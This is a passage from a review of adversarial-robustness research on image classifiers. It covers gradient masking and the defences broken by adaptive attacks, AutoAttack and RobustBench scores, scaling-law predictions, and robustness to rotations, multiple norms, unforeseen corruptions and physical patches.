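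The people who run a white-box test have usually designed the defence. They would need to show that no attack succeeds, while a critic only has to find one that does. Critics have re-tested published defences several times since 2018, and most of those defences failed, with adversarial training the main exception.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested the defences from all nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that argued for white-box robustness without a proof. They used the designers' datasets and budgets, so no attack could succeed merely by making larger changes. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for a form of gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The attacks broke six of these seven completely and one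 partly.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from clean patches | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs that lie unusually far from their neighbours | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | 0% |
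| Random resizing and padding | Rescales the image and adds a border of random width | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards one that a generative model rates as likely | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from a generator | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on adversarial examples made against an earlier model | 15% |

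Most of these figures are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. The input transformations and random resizing were tested on ImageNet classifiers, Defense-GAN on an MNIST classifier, and cascade training at a smaller ε of 0.015.

Athalye and colleagues found three kinds of obfuscated gradient. In one kind, shattered gradients, the gradient is missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a step with no useful slope. Suppose the two-feature classifier with score 2x₁ − x₂ first rounds each feature to one decimal place. A tiny change to the input (0.50, 0.60) now leaves the score at exactly 0.40, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. But the corner (0.30, 0.80) is still within the budget and still scores −0.20. To find such points, Athalye and colleagues use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the defended model normally but computes the gradient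 as if the rounding step had returned its input unchanged. The gradient is then (2, −1) again, and PGD reaches the corner.

Thermometer encoding has the same weakness as rounding. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, and small changes to the value usually don't change the code. Its designers' own attack left 50% accuracy, or 80% when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. BPDA lowered these figures to 0% and 30%. The combination was therefore less robust than adversarial training alone, probably because the network had trained against an attack too weak to prepare it for a stronger one.

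Stochastic gradients arise when a defence behaves differently each time it runs. A gradient computed from one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Athalye and colleagues attacked random resizing this way and lowered its accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. The defence's designers had dismissed an attack over a large set of random patterns as "computationally impossible". Averaging over ten draws was enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning.

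The remaining kind, vanishing or exploding gradients, occurs in defences that run a long loop of computation before classifying. The gradient may shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control as it passes back through every step. An attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged. For Defense-GAN, these were the generator's own outputs, and searching them would have defeated a perfect version of the defence. The real version altered these images slightly, and a second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time.

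The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the robustness claimed for either. PGD training kept 47% accuracy, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured. Cascade training did much worse, but its designers had tested it properly and reported only 16%, at a small perturbation budget where PGD training kept over 70%. Nine papers are a small sample, but Athalye and colleagues did not pick them for their weakness. Seven of the nine defences failed, which suggests that a designer's own white-box test was poor evidence of robustness in 2018.

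### The warning signs and their limits

A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, and an attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. Results that contradict such expectations suggest that the attack is failing for technical reasons. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack;
- a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack;
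- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs;
- random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none;
- a larger budget does not lead to more successful attacks.

Thermometer encoding showed one of these signs in its designers' own results. Adversarial examples transferred from another network cut its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.

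Athalye and colleagues warned that the list of five signs might not cover every case of gradient masking. Later designers still treated it as a checklist, and claimed that a defence with none of the signs did not depend on masked gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which had passed all five checks. This defence adds random noise inside a network and learns during adversarial training how much to add. On 100 classes of ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained network scored 50.9% under ten-step PGD without the noise and 60.6% with it. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's score fell to 44.5%, below the score of the network without noise.

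The result was similar for a vision transformer, a different type of network, trained on all 1,000 classes. Noise appeared to raise its accuracy under attack from 27.2% to 31.1%, but an attack that averaged over just five draws of the noise lowered the figure to 25.9%. In both cases the noise had weakened the network slightly while making its gradients harder to follow. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist, and note that even this attack may miss some masking.

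By 2020 many designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen of these defences. For each one, they worked out what was stopping the standard attacks and designed a separate search to get around it. They concluded that nobody could automate this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later researchers showed to be ineffective.

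Researchers have continued to find masking since then. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of robustness testing, describes two recent cases. The first is diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean up each input, much as PixelDefend did. Its apparent robustness collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly and took enough samples to account for its randomness. The second case shows that adversarial training is also susceptible. TRADES, a widely used variant, can mask gradients under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting.

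### A fixed set of attacks

Experts need time to design custom attacks, and two experts may get different results. A designer who sets the step size, number of steps and loss function for a test can also weaken it by accident, or stop looking for a stronger attack once the score is high. In 2020, Croce and Hein addressed these problems with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning and is the same for every defence.

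Two of the four attacks are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, which can fail against a very confident network. If a designer multiplies all a network's output scores by 100, its answers stay the same, but a lead of 2 for the correct class becomes a lead of 200. The gradient is then proportional to about e⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The other version therefore uses a loss that divides the gap between two classes' scores by the spread among the highest scores, so multiplying every score by the same number has no effect. It also targets particular wrong classes in turn.

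The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's predicted class. The fourth, Square, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help the attack. It doesn't use gradients, so it is included to catch networks whose misleading gradients make the other three attacks fail.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports the results of each attack separately for a face-recognition network on 1,024 images at ε = 0.031. Square alone left 88.8% accuracy, FAB left 16.9%, and each version of APGD left 0.9%, but no image survived all four.

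Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than fifty published models. According to Talluri, in all but one case they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, often by more than ten percentage points. The difference is much smaller for carefully trained and tested networks. On modern adversarially trained networks, forty steps of PGD with a suitable loss typically give an accuracy only about one percentage point above AutoAttack's.

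Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Because a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to unusual defences, they accept only defences that have gradients that are not generally zero, give the same output every time for a given input, and run no optimisation loop when classifying. These rules roughly exclude shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients respectively. They also exclude some defences with real guarantees, such as randomised smoothing.

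Designers can still adapt to AutoAttack, deliberately or not, so RobustBench also accepts results from custom attacks and reports the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Custom attacks have lowered the scores of several entries. One team added a component based on differential equations to an adversarially trained network that scored 66.56%. The new version scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples transferred from the original network reduced this to 64.20%. Another team added a filter called MeanSparse to the leading network, apparently raising its score from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack using BPDA reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the score without the filter. In both cases, the addition had interfered with AutoAttack without making the network more robust.

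Such corrections are small compared with the failures of 2018. There are larger corrections at the bottom of RobustBench, including four defences whose robust accuracy AutoAttack reduced to less than 1.5%. Two of these were published at major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Nearly all the networks near the top were trained adversarially, sometimes with a further component.

### AI agents as attackers

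AutoAdvExBench makes it possible to test directly Tramèr and colleagues' view that adaptive attacks are hard to automate. An AI agent receives a paper describing a defence, together with its code, and has to produce images that defeat it. The benchmark measures success by running the defended classifier on those images. Carlini and colleagues started from more than 600,000 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code. They could get the code of only 46 papers to run, mostly because of outdated software or missing instructions. Those papers gave them 51 implementations, and they added 24 simplified ones from a course for people learning to evaluate defences.

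In the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The best agent on the real implementations broke 21%. Giving an agent the published attack on a defence did not help it much, which suggests that working with messy research code was at least as hard as finding an idea for an attack. The later conference version reported 30% on the real implementations for Claude Opus 4 alone, and 37% for all the agents combined.

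AI models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are best read as a minimum for what agents can do in late 2026. They are limited evidence about adversarial training, because Carlini and colleagues included only one or a few versions of it, on the grounds that an attack on one would work on the others. For defences in general, however, agents could make it practical to run adaptive tests on every new paper. A successful attack would be conclusive whether a person or an agent produced it, since anyone can check the images.

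### Scores on CIFAR-10 since 2017

The most closely followed score is robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. RobustBench lists the network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04%, less than two points below the accuracy they measured with their own 20-step attack. This is good evidence that the network's robustness was genuine, because several years of research into better attacks within the same budget lowered the score only slightly.

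TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, reached 53.08%. It minimises the sum of two terms:

L(f(x), y) + β × max over δ in S of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. In the second, D measures how far the model's output probabilities move when an attacker changes the input. The TRADES attacker tries to make them move as far as possible without using the true label. β sets the weight of the second term, and a larger β favours stability under attack over accuracy on clean images. The TRADES network had nine points higher robust accuracy and about two points lower clean accuracy than the network of Mądry and colleagues. It was trained with a slightly smaller perturbation budget, 7.9/255.

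A simpler change, stopping training early, gave almost the same improvement. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how robust accuracy on test images usually peaks soon after the first planned cut in the learning rate and then declines, which researchers call robust overfitting. In one run by Yan and colleagues, the best saved version of a small network had 45.8% robust accuracy, and the version at the end of training had 41.7%. Clean accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.4% between the two versions, so choosing by clean accuracy alone would have selected the less robust one.

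Rice and colleagues drew attention to this decline in 2020 and showed that stopping training early could match most of the more elaborate methods of the time. Their network, trained with ordinary PGD, scores 53.42% on the leaderboard, just above TRADES, whose network is half as wide. Much of the apparent progress in training methods may therefore have come from stopping at a better time. Changing the objective can also help. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports no robust overfitting when the attacker maximises a wrong class's lead over the correct one, as Cevher proposed, instead of the training loss.

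Robust overfitting suggests a shortage of data, in line with the theory of Schmidt and colleagues, so researchers began to add pictures from image generators to the CIFAR-10 training set. The leaderboard contains four networks of one design, WideResNet-70-16, whose main difference is the extra training data:

| Synthetic images added | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
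| 1 million | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million, from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training recipes also differ in other ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of data. But the last improvement is hard to explain by the quantity of data, because Wang and colleagues used half as many synthetic images as the 2021 team and still gained more than four points. Image quality evidently matters a great deal. Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, so at least part of the trade-off between them in earlier networks came from too little data or poor training and was not inherent to robustness.

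The top entry is a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), trained with 300 million synthetic images. Its clean accuracy is 93.68% and its robust accuracy is 73.71%. It still led the table in April 2026, and Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that none of the leaderboard's 98 robust networks was newer than 2024. This may be because progress has become difficult, or because fewer researchers now submit their networks.

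Fast adversarial training methods use fewer attack steps, because a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. These methods sometimes fail suddenly, leaving a network with almost no resistance to PGD, as happened to the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that failed in half of its runs until the researchers added a safeguard. With the safeguard, all four runs succeeded, and a small ResNet-18 averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, six points above Mądry and colleagues' much larger network.

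Robust networks make more mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel compared the networks on the leaderboard with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar design, and found that clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on average for the robust networks. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10, almost six points more than the most robust network. On CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures in 100 classes, the average loss was 17.5 points, and the average robust accuracy was 32.1%. These averages are approximate, because about half of the comparisons use a related design where no exact match was available.

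Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost thirty points between 2017 and 2024 under a demanding test, and the gain has held up against attackers who know everything about the network. These results cover only ℓ∞ changes of at most 8/255 to very small images. Yan and colleagues' network had 45.8% accuracy within this budget, but only 8.1% when they gave the attacker an ℓ1 budget of 12.

### What more computing power could achieve

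Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether larger networks and more data would eventually close the remaining gap. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images from seven generator settings. This gave 233 combinations of network and dataset. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. If the synthetic images were as good as real ones, the formula would be

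L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. For lower-quality images, B and E are larger.

The fitted formula implied that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of that size on more data. Its robust accuracy was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the previous one. The formula also predicted the losses on two sets of synthetic images that were not used to fit it. It seems reliable within the range of the experiments.

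Beyond that range, it predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network needed. That is some 3,000 years of computation on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. The prediction is uncertain because it extrapolates across nine powers of ten, and it assumes that training methods and network designs stay the same. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is impractical and that the field needs more efficient methods. Their results and those of Wang and colleagues show that such methods are possible.

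The predicted ceiling led the team to check the attacked images. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled these images without first seeing the originals. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 correctly, the three humans' average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted limit. The humans did markedly better on the unaltered versions of the difficult images, so poor picture quality was not the only cause of their mistakes.

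The team judged that the original label was no longer valid for 727 of the images, because too few labellers recognised the original class. In some, the object had become unclear. In 39% of the 727, the object now looked like one from another class, and most labellers made the same mistake as the network.

The comparison with humans is weaker than the matching figures suggest. The human sample was very small, with only three researchers from one team. AutoAttack also designed the changes to fool the network, without access to the humans' visual systems, so the 90.5% does not measure human accuracy under an equally direct attack. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 images, the network's accuracy rose to 79.5% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.5%. Some of the human improvement follows automatically from removing images that people had got wrong.

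Even so, the study shows a problem with the benchmark. Researchers chose a budget of 8/255 on the assumption that perturbations within it don't change an image's true label, but attacks on a very robust network did change it for about 7% of the test images. To score 100%, a network would have to give those images their original labels, even though people would no longer do so.

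## Experiments that change the kind of perturbation

White-box benchmarks usually test a network against the same kind of perturbation it was trained on. Other experiments still give the attacker full access to the model but allow kinds of perturbation that training did not cover. Adversarial training nearly always protects much less against these, and sometimes leaves a network easier to fool than ordinary training does.

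### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate each picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its size in each direction. They tried 775 combinations of angle and shift on every picture, and counted a picture as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
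|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ changes | 1.2% | 6.0% | not tested |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten random rotations and shifts | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |

On MNIST, ℓ∞ training made the network far more vulnerable to shifts. Shifts of up to three pixels, with no rotation, cut its accuracy to 34.1%, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the effect is small and its direction varies. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) tested a TRADES network that was 53.0% accurate under ℓ∞ attack. Under rotations and shifts, it was 18.5% accurate, compared with 25.9% for an ordinary network.

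Gradient attacks are bad at finding the worst rotation. Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 steps of PGD on the angle and shift left 62.7% accuracy, while trying ten random combinations left 20.1%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss and found many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat regions. Mądry and colleagues had based their conjecture that PGD can stand in for other gradient attacks on finding peaks of nearly equal height for ℓ∞ changes, so the conjecture does not carry over to rotations. The random search needs only the network's outputs, so an outsider could run it with ten queries.

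The last row of the table comes from adversarial training with that random search as the attack. For each training picture, Engstrom and colleagues drew ten rotations and shifts and trained on the one with the highest loss. On ImageNet, this gained about 20 points over training on random rotations and shifts. The min-max method works for spatial changes too, as long as the designer includes them in S.

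### Training against several kinds of change

A designer who expects several kinds of attack can train against all of them. Tramèr and Boneh, who proved in a simple model that robustness to one kind of perturbation can rule out robustness to another, also tested two ways of doing this on real images. Both make one adversarial example of each kind for every training input. The "max" scheme trains only on the example with the highest loss, and the "avg" scheme averages the losses of all of them. If an input has a loss of 0.4 under the ℓ∞ attack and 1.2 under the ℓ1 attack, "max" uses 1.2 and "avg" uses 0.8. The "max" scheme matches an attacker who picks the most damaging kind of perturbation for each input. Both schemes run a separate attack for each kind, so the computation grows with the number of kinds.

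They first needed a better ℓ1 attack. The standard ℓ1 version of PGD changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient at each step, which is very slow. Their attack spreads each step over many of the values with the largest gradients.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255. The ℓ1 budget is enough to change seven of an image's 3,072 values from one extreme to the other. The last column gives union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under both kinds of attack.

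| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, "avg" | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, "max" | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Joint training gave the best union accuracy, but both jointly trained networks did worse on each kind of attack than the network that specialised in it. If gaining robustness to one kind did not reduce robustness to the other, a single network could reach a union accuracy of 66.2%, the lower of the two specialists' scores. The "max" network fell five points short of that. When Tramèr and Boneh paired ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts, the shortfall was also about five points on CIFAR-10, and nearly eight on MNIST. They tested 1,000 images per network, so each accuracy is uncertain by up to about three points.

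The jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks resisted every attack on their training images and made errors only on new images, which suggests that resisting several kinds of perturbation takes even more data than resisting one.

### Gradient masking caused by the training itself

Training on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together went much worse on MNIST. Networks trained on only one of these types scored 78.5%, 71.8% and 91.1%, respectively, against attacks of that type, but the "max" network's union accuracy, the share of inputs it classified correctly under every attack, was only 52.4%. PGD alone overestimated this network's robustness. Under ℓ2 changes, it scored 75.7% against PGD but 59.7% against the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's answers. Its accuracy against the three ℓ2 attacks that Tramèr and Boneh ran, taken together, was 56.0%.

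The cause is the thresholding that Mądry and colleagues had found in their MNIST network. A typical filter in its first layer outputs zero until a pixel value exceeds 0.3, then rises in proportion to the excess. Most pixels in a digit are black, with a value of 0, so an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can never switch these filters on. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2 can switch them on by turning four black pixels completely white. But the slope at 0 is zero for every black pixel, so the gradient doesn't indicate which four to choose. The loss is mostly flat, with sudden steps that PGD rarely finds.

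The same mechanism had already misled people who tested networks trained only on ℓ∞ changes. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network scored 78.1% against ℓ2 PGD but 14.0% against the Boundary Attack. The network trained against ℓ2 PGD scored only 74.7% against ℓ2 PGD, although it really does resist ℓ2 changes. Thresholding would therefore have given the ℓ2 network a lower training loss. Training finds that solution when ℓ∞ examples are included, and the ℓ2 network ended up robust only because training on ℓ2 examples alone failed to find it.

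This weakens a common argument for PGD training, that using a strong attack during training prevents gradient masking. On MNIST, PGD is a strong attack for ℓ∞ perturbations but a weak one for ℓ2 perturbations when the network uses thresholds, and a network can lower its training loss by exploiting that weakness. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or extending certified defences to several perturbation types, but both would require a lot of computation. They did not find this masking on CIFAR-10, where gradient attacks were the strongest they tried.

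### Combined attacks

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who makes only one kind of change to each image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who splits the budget, for example by using half of the allowed rotation and half of the allowed ℓ∞ change. Against their "max" networks, mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Both results roughly match what Tramèr and Boneh had proved for linear classifiers.

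Rowe and colleagues object that nothing forces an attacker to split the budget, since a rotated picture with faint noise looks the same to a person as a rotated picture without it. Their attacker first finds the worst rotation and shift, and then adds ℓ∞ noise with the full budget. They trained several versions of TRADES on CIFAR-10:

| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ | Rotation and shift | Either one | Both at once |
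|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.9% | 53.0% | 18.5% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whichever is worse | 84.7% | 50.7% | 77.4% | 49.9% | 14.3% |
| Both at once | 82.8% | 39.8% | 68.0% | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| A random choice of the three | 83.7% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 49.2% | 35.3% |

The accuracy of the network in the third row drops from 49.9% to 14.3% when the attacker combines the two changes. Oddly, training only on combined changes gave less protection against them than training on a random mixture. Even the 35.3% may be too high, because the attack assumes that the worst rotation without noise is also the worst one to add noise to. A designer who lists every kind of change an attacker might make therefore still has to consider how the attacker could combine them.

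### Whether the loss has shrunk

Training one network against both ℓ∞ changes and rotations on CIFAR-10 may now lose slightly less accuracy than it once did. Tramèr and Boneh's joint network fell about five points short of the best possible union accuracy, and Rowe and colleagues' network fell about three points short. This is weak evidence of progress because the budgets, training methods and attacks all differed.

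Recent work on training against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together reports higher scores. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights to an earlier multi-norm method by Jiang and Singh. It reports the best union accuracy yet on CIFAR-10 for a small network, at two sets of budgets. This does not show that joint training now loses less robustness relative to training against a single norm, because single-norm models have also improved since 2019. Showing that would require a comparison with single-norm models trained with the same network, data and method.

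Researchers also define "union" differently. In *S2O* it means the share of images classified correctly under all three kinds of attack, so it cannot exceed the lowest of the separate scores. *Generalist++* (2025) defines it as the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 scores. A network with 50% accuracy under one attack and 70% under the other would score 60% by the second definition and at most 50% by the first.

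*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), which covers 21 attacks, gives more direct evidence that the conflict persists. In one experiment, an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network was trained for three more epochs (passes through the data) on one type of attack, and the change in its accuracy under the others was measured. Training on "semantic" attacks, which imitate changes such as natural corruptions, often lowered robustness to ℓp attacks. But networks trained on different tasks in sequence tend to lose some of what they learned earlier, so this experiment probably overstates the conflict that joint training would face.

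The computation required has fallen more clearly. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes a method by Croce and Hein that fine-tunes a robust network on only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations, which is enough to make it robust to the ℓp norms in between.

### Attacks that the designer did not foresee

Joint training still assumes that the designer knows the attacks in advance. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test without that assumption. They trained 48 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet and attacked them with changes such as adversarial fog, snow and warping. They scored each network's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training against that attack. A score near 100 means the network does about as well as one trained against the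 attack.

Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1. Over the same range, the average score on six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5, and at 32/255 it was 31.8. An undefended network scored 14.0, so ℓ∞ training helped against unforeseen attacks, but beyond a certain budget, gains against ℓ∞ attacks came with losses against the others. Training on ℓ2 changes gave a higher average of 50.7. Training on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together took twice the computation and reached 50.9.

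Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues extended the benchmark in a 2023 revision of the same paper, using all 1,000 classes and eight main attacks. One overlays wood-grain rings, another covers the picture with coloured polygons, and a third alters the frequencies that JPEG compression stores. Each attack runs PGD on the settings of the effect, such as the brightness of each snowflake, rather than on the pixels. The researchers checked with human volunteers that the pictures remained recognisable. The last column averages accuracy over the eight attacks.

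| Network and training | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |

Adversarial training clearly helps a given network. But a large modern network with no adversarial training beats an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the unforeseen attacks, even though it classifies no images correctly under the ℓ∞ attack. DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images, has the highest average, 27.7%. An ℓ∞ score is therefore a poor way to rank different networks for general robustness.

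These averages overstate every network's robustness, since a real attacker would choose whichever attack works best. The ViT in the table keeps 52.6% accuracy under the JPEG attack but only 8.1% under the polygons, so its accuracy against an attacker who can choose the attack is at most 8.1%. For ConvNeXt-V2-large that limit is zero, because the JPEG attack always succeeds.

Some additions to adversarial training improve accuracy under unforeseen attacks. On a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues raised average accuracy from 37.3% to 45.1% by combining ℓ∞ training at 4/255 with PixMix, which blends training pictures with other images. PixMix alone scored 15.0%. A network trained on several ℓp norms reached 51.1%, but its advantage over single-norm training is uncertain because the paper compares it with a single-norm baseline of 21.4%, while its tables list single-norm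 networks at over 40%, and at 51.5% with extra synthetic data.

*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) finds that adversarially trained networks resist only the norms they trained on, while methods that clean up the input also resist others. However, the paper promotes its own clean-up method, and some earlier clean-up methods lost their apparent robustness when researchers computed the gradients correctly. The paper also reports that, within a single norm, adversarial training held up better than earlier clean-up methods when the attack algorithm changed.

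### Stickers and eyeglass frames

Someone attacking a camera-based system usually cannot adjust every pixel by a tiny amount, but can stick something on an object. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested adversarial training against two well-known attacks of this kind. In one, the attacker prints a pattern on eyeglass frames to fool face recognition, and in the other, the attacker puts stickers on a stop sign. Both attacks let the attacker change colours freely, but only within a small area, which for the frames is 6.5% of the picture.

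The best ℓ∞-trained face-recognition network identified fewer than 40% of faces correctly under strong eyeglass attacks and fewer than 70% with no attack. On stop signs, the best ℓ∞-trained network stayed below 50%. Adversarial training could still produce ℓ∞ robustness on these datasets. When Wu and colleagues raised the training budget gradually to 8/255, the face-recognition network kept 69.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at that budget. But networks trained this way were even weaker against the eyeglasses than the best ℓ∞-trained network.

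Wu and colleagues then kept the training method and changed S. Their attacker can place a rectangle anywhere on the picture and fill it with almost any pattern. To find a strong attack with little computation, they slid a plain grey rectangle over the picture, kept the position that raised the loss most, and ran PGD on the pixels inside it. The rectangle covered about 10% of a face picture or 5% of a traffic sign. Networks trained on these examples kept over 90% accuracy under the stop-sign attack, still recognised every clean stop sign, and did much better against the eyeglasses than networks trained with ℓ∞ perturbations. They also resisted adversarial patches covering 20% of a face picture, twice the area used in training.

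Training did not include eyeglass frames or the sticker shapes used in the attacks, so the networks learned something more general than the rectangles they saw. But all these attacks cover only a small part of the image, so the result gives no reason to expect protection against rotations or fog. The stop-sign test used only 40 images, so each image accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues simulated these attacks by pasting the frames and stickers onto digital pictures. A real sticker has to survive printing and work from many angles and in changing light, so real attacks should be harder. They also gave the simulated attacker the network's weights. For both reasons, the measured accuracies are probably lower than a defender would see against the same attacks on a road.

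### Natural changes without an attacker

Images can also differ from a network's training data for ordinary reasons, such as a new place or camera. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* points out that adding a small, bounded δ to each image cannot represent such variation. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), by Taori and colleagues, tested many networks on images with naturally occurring differences. Methods that improved robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial training, did little or nothing to improve robustness consistently to natural ones. Training on 1,000 times more data helped, but most of the drop in accuracy remained.

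Taori and colleagues recommend comparing networks of similar clean accuracy, because a better classifier usually does better on new data too. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and so starts at a disadvantage. Nobody chooses natural changes to cause mistakes, so these results do not measure security, but they are evidence against the hope that a network that resists ℓp attacks recognises images more as people do and is therefore more reliable in general. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) notes that the weak link between artificial and natural robustness was established for networks trained from scratch, which leaves open whether the link is also weak for networks that start from large-scale pre-training.

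### Who chooses the perturbation set

Designers can reply that a defence should be judged only against the set of perturbations S that it names. Some critics called the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues overfitted because ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks broke it. Tramèr and Boneh consider this somewhat unfair, since the network "achieves exactly what it was trained to do". Researchers can test a robustness claim only if it specifies S, and if some kinds of robustness exclude each other, no defence could provide all of them.

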